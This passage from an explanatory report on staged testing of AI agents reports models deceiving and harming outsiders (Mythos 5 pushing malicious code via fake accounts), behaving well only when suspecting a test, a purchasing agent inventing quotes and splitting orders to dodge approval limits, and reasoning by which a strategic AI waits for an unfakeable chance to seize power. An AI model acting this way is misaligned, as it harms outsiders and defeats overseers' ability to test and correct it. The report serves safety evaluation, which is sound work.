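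The simulated rates were more than twice as high as the real ones. There is also no single correct simulated rate, because the rate depends on how strong an incentive the scenario gives the model to act harmfully. In Anthropic's version of the exercise, where the only solution lay outside the permitted area, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. Nobody knows how often real tasks create an incentive that strong.

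The replays also had no human participants. A language model wrote the responses, so the replays can't show how long Mythos 5 could have deceived other human reviewers or how it would have reacted to them. The only evidence about Demir, the student who caught the malicious code, comes from the real event.

The sandbox revealed more than the real event about how reliably the Anthropic research model would stop after recognising a real company. The model stopped in the real run, but when Anthropic replayed that moment for up to ten actions at a time, it stopped in only 5.5% of replays. It may have stopped later in longer replays, but someone who saw only the real run would have been too optimistic about its judgement.

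Replays can also test a remedy. Anthropic changed the instructions so that the research model could end an impossible task without penalty by giving a valid reason. After this change, the model abandoned the task within four turns every time its original target went down.

Andon Labs has recreated a less serious event in a similar way. A radio station run by Gemini had played a song strongly associated with Nazi marches after a listener requested it. Petersson's team copied the station with its real history and repeated the request 25 times for each of several models. Grok 4.3 played the song more than 90% of the time and Gemini 3.5 Flash about half the time, while Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 never did. Petersson reports that starting from a real history greatly reduced signs that the models believed they were in a simulation, especially in the first few turns.

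These results count heavily against the claim that no simulation can show how an advanced AI behaves after release. But each team knew what to look for because the event had already happened. Anthropic's pre-release tests used similar simulations and gave no warning, so these incidents cast more doubt on testers' ability to think of the right scenario than on their ability to simulate it.

### Why newer models score better

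Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took harmful actions in about 30% of runs in Anthropic's version of the exercise, compared with about 80% for Mythos 5. Anthropic is cautious about this improvement because both models acted harmfully only after stating that their surroundings were simulated. They were right about the simulation, so they might act harmfully less often toward real people. Anthropic can't tell how much less often, since nobody has put these models in the same position with real targets.

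AISI has the opposite concern about its own low figures for the same models. It found that newer Anthropic models were much more likely than Mythos 5 to recognise that the exercise was a test of alignment. If they held back for that reason, they could be more dangerous than 1% or 0.3% suggests. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic suggests better alignment training may have contributed to the low figures, while AISI cannot rule out that the models were cautious because they recognised a test.

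Some evidence favours better training as the explanation. Anthropic found that adding more alignment exercises to training reduced biased reasoning on a separate test. It also had newer models continue the PyPI record from the point where Mythos 5 had committed to its plan. Opus 5 declined to take the next step every time and Mythos 5.1 about 85% of the time, while Mythos 5 declined only about 23% of the time. The record came from the real internet, so it contained fewer signs of an artificial setting. But the models continued another model's work for just one turn, and on the research model's record Opus 5 almost never declined.

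A rough calculation shows how much recognition would have to explain. Suppose that the newer models would attack as often as Mythos 5 (60% of runs) whenever they didn't suspect a test, and never when they did. If they suspected a test in a share $a$ of runs, the observed attack rate would be

$$0.60 \times (1-a).$$

To bring this down to Opus 5's 1%, the model would have to suspect a test in about 98% of runs, and to reach Mythos 5.1's 0.3%, in 99.5%. Recognizing the test could explain the whole improvement only if the model suspected a test in almost every run and suspicion always prevented an attack.

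Mythos 5 does not meet the second condition. It attacked in 60% of runs and, when asked afterwards, identified the exercise as a test of alignment in 45% of runs. These figures add up to more than 100%, so it probably attacked in some runs whose purpose it could have identified. Better training therefore probably explains at least part of the improvement.

The size of that part is much harder to estimate, because a model may not voice its suspicions. Mythos 5 raised the possibility of an alignment test in only 2% of its runs without being asked, compared with 45% when asked. Runs in which a newer model voiced no suspicion therefore do not reliably show how it behaves when it suspects nothing.

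A low score can also come from a lack of opportunity. GPT-5.5 never delivered malicious code in AISI's exercises, but it mainly cited practical obstacles, such as difficulty carrying out the attack. Opus 5.5 also scored zero, but it mainly reasoned that attacking would be harmful or out of bounds. An easier target might raise GPT-5.5's score more than Opus 5.5's.

### Whether to discount misconduct in a simulation

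People who crash cars in a video game are not necessarily dangerous drivers. Similarly, a tester can reasonably dismiss a harmful act in a sandbox because the model thought nobody would get hurt, but only if the model actually believed this, would not have acted that way otherwise, and would not mistakenly believe it around real people.

Mythos 5 clearly fails the last condition, since it called real people simulated. It mostly fails the second as well, because it kept attacking in situations where it said, when asked, the attack would hurt someone. Its response to the unambiguous line in the PyPI replays shows that information about reality can sometimes stop it, but a real victim can't be relied on to supply such a line at the right moment.

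Even a model that would never harm people it thought were real can be dangerous if it sometimes mistakes them for simulations. Let $b$ be the share of tempting real situations in which it makes this mistake, $s$ its rate of misconduct when it thinks that nothing is real, and $r$ its rate otherwise. Its overall rate of misconduct in those situations is

$$b\,s + (1-b)\,r.$$

If $s = 30\%$, $r = 0$ and $b$ were only 0.76%, the rate at which OpenAI found suspicions of a test in real coding work, the model would misbehave in about 0.23% of tempting situations. But biased reasoning makes a model more likely to mistake a real situation for a test when the mistake is convenient. If a difficult task with a tempting shortcut raised $b$ to 50%, the model would misbehave 15% of the time. An average over ordinary work could therefore badly understate the risk in the cases that matter most.

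Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to treat misconduct as important evidence of an alignment failure even when the model says it is in a simulation. One reason is that some rules apply whether or not anyone can get hurt. In AISI's exercises, GPT-6 Astra stated that its tool results were fabricated in 89% of runs and attacked outsiders in 32%, so at least 21% of runs contained both. Astra may have been right that nobody would suffer, but its instructions still prohibited attacking those targets.

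The advice is sound as long as "important evidence" does not mean a forecast of the real-world rate of misconduct. Suppose a tester thinks there is a 20% chance that a model is reckless, meaning that it would harm people it knew were real. A reckless model misbehaves in 80% of tests, while a model that is not reckless misbehaves in 40%, and only because it has recognised a simulation. Seeing one act of misconduct should raise the tester's estimate from 20% to about 33%, which is a real change but far from proof.

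The tester can then repeat the test with convincing evidence that the people are real. If a reckless model still misbehaves 80% of the time but the other kind only 5%, seeing the model misbehave again raises the estimate to about 89%. AISI ran this kind of experiment with its edited summaries, so its findings about Mythos 5 are much stronger evidence than the refund episode is about Fable. The same approach could show whether Fable would also look for a reason not to refund a customer it believed was real.

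Telling a model in a sandbox that the people around it are real is a lie. If models learn that testers do this, they may start to doubt the same statement when it is true.

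## Testing in steps from simulation to release, and the situations no trial can cover

A tester can make that statement truthfully only by letting the agent deal with real people, which puts them at risk. Some researchers therefore treat simulation and real deployment as successive stages. They make the test real one part at a time and move on only when the results so far justify the extra risk.

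### Two staged schemes

Singh and colleagues divide AI sandboxes into five overlapping types. Simulation-based sandboxes imitate the whole setting. Digital twins are models updated with live data to match a real machine or process. Security sandboxes are for staging attacks, and agent-based sandboxes let an agent use software tools over many steps. In a regulatory sandbox, a public authority supervises a limited trial.

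Their paper also orders tests from a fixed benchmark through simulation, real software and real hardware to a supervised field trial and permanent monitoring. Each stage drops one assumption and adds a new danger, so whenever testers move to the next stage, they have to state which assumption they are now checking and what will limit the damage. Later stages don't replace earlier ones, since testers can't use a field trial to explain a software fault that nobody logged. The later stages are still needed because a simulation can't show how quickly a real emergency stop responds.

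That order suits robots and industrial machinery. For software agents, *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) recommends seven stages. Testers first replay known failures, then try the agent in simulated worlds, then in a sandbox with imitated tools, and then against people and programs that attack it. The agent then runs in shadow mode, where it receives real inputs but software blocks anything it tries to do. In a canary release, it handles a small share of real work, and testers can quickly withdraw the agent. The last stage is monitoring, which continues for as long as the agent is in use.

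The survey attaches conditions to these stages. A known serious failure must not return, and the rate of catastrophic events in stress tests must stay under a limit. During the canary release, a jump in rule-breaking should trigger the agent's automatic withdrawal. For high-risk scenarios, Qi and colleagues say many teams typically accept a limit of 0.1%.

A limit that strict is hard to check with real people. By the earlier rule for clean records, checking it takes about 3,000 runs without a catastrophe. That many runs can easily be done in simulation, whereas a pilot with 400 clean orders shows only that the rate is below about 0.75%. The evidence that a system meets the strictest limits therefore tends to come from the least realistic stages of testing.

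### A purchasing agent in six steps

The table combines these schemes with deployment simulation.

| Step | What becomes real | New evidence | New danger | Reason to stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Only the agent | How its conduct changes when testers vary one factor | False confidence | Serious misconduct that retraining doesn't remove |
| Isolated execution | Its software, permissions and spending limits | Whether it gets round its limits | Escape to outside systems | Any outside contact, or a limit that doesn't hold |
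| Replay of real use | The requests and messages people wrote | A forecast for ordinary work | Exposure of private records | A forecast above a limit set in advance |
| Supervised pilot | Money, and people who react | Situations nobody scripted | Limited losses for people who agreed to take part | A harmful act that the supervisor missed |
| Limited release | People who didn't volunteer | Conduct under normal supervision | Harm to people who never agreed | A jump in misconduct, or any irreparable harm |
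| Comparison with forecasts | Nothing further | How wrong the earlier steps were | Harm that continues while data comes in | Forecasts too inaccurate to justify expansion |

Suppose an agent buys parts for a lift-repair company, and its developer worries that it will invent rival quotes to push prices down. It does so in 200 of 5,000 simulated negotiations, or 4%. After retraining, it does so in 10 of 5,000, or 0.2%. The simulated suppliers may be too trusting or too suspicious for 0.2% to be a reliable forecast of the agent's behaviour after release, but the comparison shows that retraining helped with these suppliers.

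The developer then runs the agent in a sealed copy of the company's purchasing software, which lets it spend up to $5,000 per order without approval. When asked to buy $12,000 of cable, the agent places three orders of $4,000. The earlier simulation could not have revealed this because it had no approval rule. The developer changes the software to add up related orders before applying the limit. Qi and colleagues recommend two sandboxes at this point, one to test whether the agent attempts unsafe acts and another to test whether somebody can induce it to bypass its controls. The isolation needs testing too, because Soares (2026) recounts in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* that supposedly closed tests repeatedly reached real companies' systems in 2026.

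Next, the developer replays 20,000 orders that an older agent handled, and forecasts from the replay that three in every 1,000 orders will involve a misleading statement. The agent then works in shadow mode for a month, drafting orders from each day's requests while human buyers place the real ones. Its inputs are now current as well as real, but no supplier responds to its drafts.

Six suppliers agree to join the pilot, and a human buyer reads every message before it goes out. Partway through the 400 orders, one supplier offers a 10% rebate if the agent stops asking competitors for quotes. The agent drafts an acceptance, which the buyer blocks. Nobody had thought to put such an offer in the simulation, so the developer adds one, retrains the agent and repeats the earlier steps.

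Dry runs can also expose faults in a pilot before it involves anyone else. Kapoor and colleagues did two dry runs of their App Store experiment without contacting Apple, and used them to fix faults in the agent's software.

In the limited release, the agent handles 2% of the company's orders for three months, 3,000 in all. The forecast implies nine misleading statements, but reviewers who read every message find 24. Without a written forecast, that rate of 0.8% might have looked acceptable, but if the forecast were right, chance would almost never produce so many. The extra cases might come from suppliers who bargain harder than the six volunteers did, or from the agent behaving worse when nobody approves its messages. The company had agreed to expand the release only if the forecast was right to within a factor of two, so it keeps the agent at 2% of orders while it investigates the cause.

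### What a chain of tests can justify

Singh and colleagues offer a rule for deciding how much a set of tests supports a claim about deployment. They grade each necessary kind of evidence as absent, weak, moderate or strong, and then cap the claim at the lowest grade:

$$\mathcal{L}(D) = \min_{d \in \text{Rel}(D)} e(d).$$

Here $D$ is the claim, $\text{Rel}(D)$ is the set of things it depends on, and $e(d)$ is the grade of the evidence for each.

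One of their examples concerns agents that do well in two public test environments, which use self-hosted websites and imitated tools. The logs are complete and others can repeat the tests, so the grades for those two qualities are strong. But there is no grade for whether permission controls would hold on real accounts, because nothing shows that they would. The tests therefore support the claim that the agents complete tasks with the powers they had in the sandbox, but not that they are safe to use with real accounts.

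Likewise, for the lift company, a million more simulated negotiations would not raise the cap, but a few days in the sealed purchasing software might, so the rule is useful for choosing the next test. It does not give a probability of safety, and several strong grades don't prove that the parts will work together. The rule also depends on someone listing everything the claim relies on, because a missing item can't lower the grade.

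### Regulatory sandboxes

Regulators have begun to supervise trials that resemble the pilot and limited release. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) runs one such scheme, AI Live Testing. A second group of eight firms, including Barclays, Experian and UBS, began testing in April, with projects that include payments by AI agents (FCA, 2026). The FCA has committed to publishing an evaluation (FCA, 2025), now due in the first quarter of 2027. MHRA's *Pioneering AI health innovations regulatory sandbox launched* describes a London scheme in which up to 10 makers of AI medical devices will work in live clinical settings, overseen by the UK medicines regulator.

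The European Union is making such schemes compulsory. EU lawmakers adopted changes to the AI Act on 8 July 2026, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a guide from the Slovenian regulator AKOS. *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) explains that the changes require at least one national sandbox to be running by 2 August 2027.

In a supervised trial, an authority can demand records and stop the trial, but supervision alone does not measure how the agent behaves. Singh and colleagues warn that people may mistake participation in a regulatory sandbox for technical validation or certification. If the lift company's agent spent a year in a sandbox and nobody checked for invented quotes, the year would reveal nothing about its honesty.

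In some proposals, "sandbox" mainly means relief from rules. FedScoop's *SEC chair considers ‘innovation exemption’ for in-house AI testing* reports on a US bill under which financial regulators would host AI tests without "unduly burdensome regulation or expectation of enforcement actions". The SANDBOX Act would create a mechanism for broad federal deregulation, according to the Center for American Progress' *The SANDBOX Act Uses AI Policy as a Trojan Horse*. Relief from enforcement can make firms more willing to run trials and report failures. But it also gives them less reason to stop a trial that is going badly, so it makes most sense when the regulator sets the stopping rules.

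### Access and protection for outside testers

The company that wants to release an agent usually decides whether it has passed. Kapoor and colleagues propose that developers give independent testers access to models before release and promise not to penalise them if their work breaks the developer's terms of service (a "safe harbour"). They argue that a company's own testers may look mainly for threats they already know about. An independent tester might have thought of the rebate offer before the pilot.

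A developer can waive only its own rules, though. A safe harbour from Anthropic would not stop Apple from banning an account that submitted a test app, or remove the legal rights of a programmer whom a test agent deceived. The AI Security Institute's July incident shows that even careful outside testers can put strangers at risk. A developer could reasonably make the protection conditional on controls like the live monitoring and restricted internet access that the institute has since adopted.

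### Good conduct under supervision

If each of the first five steps caught half of all flaws, independently of the others, only one flaw in 32 would survive them. This calculation fails for any flaw that all five steps miss for the same reason. The most worrying example is a flaw that would appear only once an AI had great power, because none of the five steps gives it that power.

Holden Karnofsky calls this the King Lear problem in *AI Safety Seems Hard to Measure*, an essay on the blog Cold Takes. Shakespeare's king leaves his kingdom to two daughters who flatter him while he is deciding and show contempt once they have power over him. Similarly, people now decide which AI systems to change, shut down or release, but later, large numbers of AI systems working throughout the economy might have a chance to take control from people permanently.

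The argument has three premises: an AI's conduct may change when people can no longer correct it, the AI can tell when that point has come, and nobody can safely test what happens afterwards. Even an AI that only wanted to avoid being shut down would have a reason to behave well during tests and to take control if it could. The essay also raises the possibility that an AI sincerely behaves well under supervision but acts differently once it has power.

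Karnofsky contrasts this with car safety. A crash test predicts real crashes fairly well, a drive on a quiet road reveals most steering faults, and an undetected fault usually leads to some accidents and a recall. But even cars can behave differently in tests. Volkswagen programmed engines to turn on their emissions controls in the laboratory, and on the road they emitted up to 40 times as much nitrogen oxide. Karnofsky guesses that regulators caught this because they could test the cars on roads and could understand the device responsible. Nobody should run the equivalent road test of an AI that could disempower humanity, and its inner workings are much harder to understand.

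A real-world trial, such as the pilot with six suppliers, doesn't solve this problem. Years from now, the purchasing agent's successors might do most of an industry's buying, at companies that no longer employ human buyers, and the pilot can't show what they would do in that position. Giving them that much power as a test would create the very danger the test was meant to check for. In Singh and colleagues' terms, the claim that an AI would be safe with such power lacks evidence for one of its necessary parts, however well the agent does in all six steps.

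### Opportunities too expensive to fake

A related argument explains how an AI could recognise its chance. *If This Were a Test, How Much Would It Cost?* considers an AI that asks how much its situation would have cost to fake, and whether any tester would have paid that much. The argument assumes that the AI

- is at least as competent as a smart human expert
- has goals that make it want to seize power or otherwise act against people's interests
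- plans ahead and acts only when it expects to succeed
- knows roughly how developers train, test and use AI systems

The argument also depends on the premise that important work will put capable AI systems in situations too expensive to fake. The essay presents this as a conjecture, because nobody has a theory of how the cost of a convincing test grows with the task's complexity.

Such an AI behaves well by default. Suppose that it gains $G$ by seizing a genuine opportunity and loses $L$ if the opportunity turns out to be a test. It benefits from acting only if its probability that the situation is real is above

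$$\frac{L}{G+L}.$$

If an AI purchasing agent would lose nine times as much by being caught as it would gain by succeeding, it has to be more than 90% sure that an illicit offer is real before accepting it. A tester can write an email offering the agent control of a $50 million account in minutes. If 999 of every 1,000 such offers are tests, the agent should put the chance that this one is real at 0.1% and refuse.

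After release, the same agent might have ten years of invoices that match bank statements, delivery records and the replies of hundreds of suppliers. If only one in 10,000 situations with that much detail is a test, any given one has a 99.99% chance of being real. To imitate such a situation, a tester has to make every relevant detail consistent, because one mistake is enough for the agent to recognize the test. Even a false date is hard to maintain if the agent has internet access, because the tester would also have to alter news, seasonal advertising and cryptographic timestamps.

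This argument also applies to open-world trials, even though they need no fakery. The agent may correctly believe that the six suppliers in its pilot are real, but the pilot offers no opportunity worth the risk. If the agent values a later chance at 1,000 times what it could steal now, a 1% risk of losing that chance is an expected loss of ten times what it would gain from the theft. It would therefore behave perfectly in a small trial, whether or not it believed the trial was real.

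### Making the test harder to recognise

Testers could give the AI less information, but they would have to keep the same limits after release. If an AI gets internet access only after release, it can tell from this that the test is over. Consistent limits are more promising, but a purchasing agent that can't see prices or past orders isn't much use. Adding deliberate errors to the released system has a similar weakness, because the company can't safely falsify the facts the agent needs for its job, and those are the facts the agent would check.

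Another proposal is to train an AI in a series of ever larger simulations, so that it is never sure it has reached the real world. *What if we make it think it's in a simulation?* rejects this because reality is so large and detailed that the AI could recognize it. For example, a superhuman AI that traded on the stock market might see a billion trades in response, each showing human-level intelligence. This objection is plausible for an AI that capable, but present models can mistake reality for a simulation, as Mythos 5 did.

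The essay on test costs calls realistic tests inside a developer's own work the most promising answer. An academic who wants to know whether a model would sabotage AI research has to make up a laboratory, while an AI company can use its own projects and data. Outside testers may therefore need access to a company's working environment as well as its model.

These tests still have to be disconnected from real consequences. The lift company could ask its agent to renegotiate last year's largest contract as though nobody had signed it, but the company would have to hide the signed copy, the records of later deliveries and every email that mentions them from the agent.

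An AI that can't tell tests from real use might also misbehave at random, with the same small probability each time. If testers run $N$ perfect tests for each real use, its first misdeed falls in a test with a probability of about

$$\frac{N}{N+1}.$$

One test per use gives 50%, and nine give 90%. With one test for every 100 uses, the figure is only about 1%.

### Replies to the objection

One reply is that dangerous behaviour would probably appear first in milder forms. The 2026 incidents partly support this, since Mythos 5 attacked strangers to finish a cybersecurity exercise and did not wait for a chance to gain more. An AI would also need nearly perfect patience to keep such behaviour hidden. If it had an independent one-in-1,000 chance of slipping on each occasion, it would almost certainly slip at least once in 10,000 occasions. Karnofsky favours deliberately creating AI systems with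 early versions of such behaviour, so that researchers can study them while the risk is low.

This reply assumes that the mild and severe forms share a cause, that someone notices the mild form, and that developers remove the cause and not just the symptom. A fall in observed deception could mean that training has made a model more honest, better at deceiving, or better at judging when it would be caught. All three remain possible even if developers retrain a model until they see no more misconduct. Any of them could explain the purchasing agent's drop from 200 invented quotes to 10.

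Models might not reason this way. *If This Were a Test, How Much Would It Cost?* says that many AI systems won't be misaligned and that many misaligned ones won't be strategic. Mythos 5's mistakes about what was real suggest that even a very capable model may misjudge its surroundings. But this reply assumes that later models will keep this weakness, and developers have good reasons to remove it, since an agent that can't tell real customers from simulated ones does its job badly. The reply also does less to answer the King Lear problem, because an AI's conduct can change with power even if it has never estimated the cost of a test.

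Interpretability researchers examine a model's internal activity, and could look for signs that it is hiding an aim or waiting for an opportunity, even when its behaviour doesn't show this. This assumes that their tools recognise the relevant thoughts and that the model doesn't disguise them. A tool that detects "I am checking whether this is a test" might miss "I need more context to do my task well", even if both thoughts lead the model to find out whether it is being tested. The thought that an opportunity is both enormous and certainly real may never have occurred during training, in which case researchers would have no example of it to guide their search.

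The test-cost essay argues that a tool that reliably detected such thoughts would make behavioural tests unnecessary. That is probably true of a perfect tool, but behavioural tests could still make an imperfect one more useful. A hidden aim might produce a detectable signal only when a scenario makes the aim relevant, and researchers can compare that signal across many versions of the scenario.

Developers can also limit how much power an AI has. Qi and colleagues advise releasing agents only within the conditions that testers have validated. Each increase in the purchasing agent's spending limit would then require new tests. This would keep the gap between tested and actual power small, provided the agent can't acquire power by other means and its behavior doesn't change suddenly at some threshold. Someone would also have to add up the power of all the copies. If 4,000 companies each let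 the agent spend $5,000 without approval, its copies could together commit $20 million before any person had to agree, even though no company's pilot would have tested more than $5,000 at a time.
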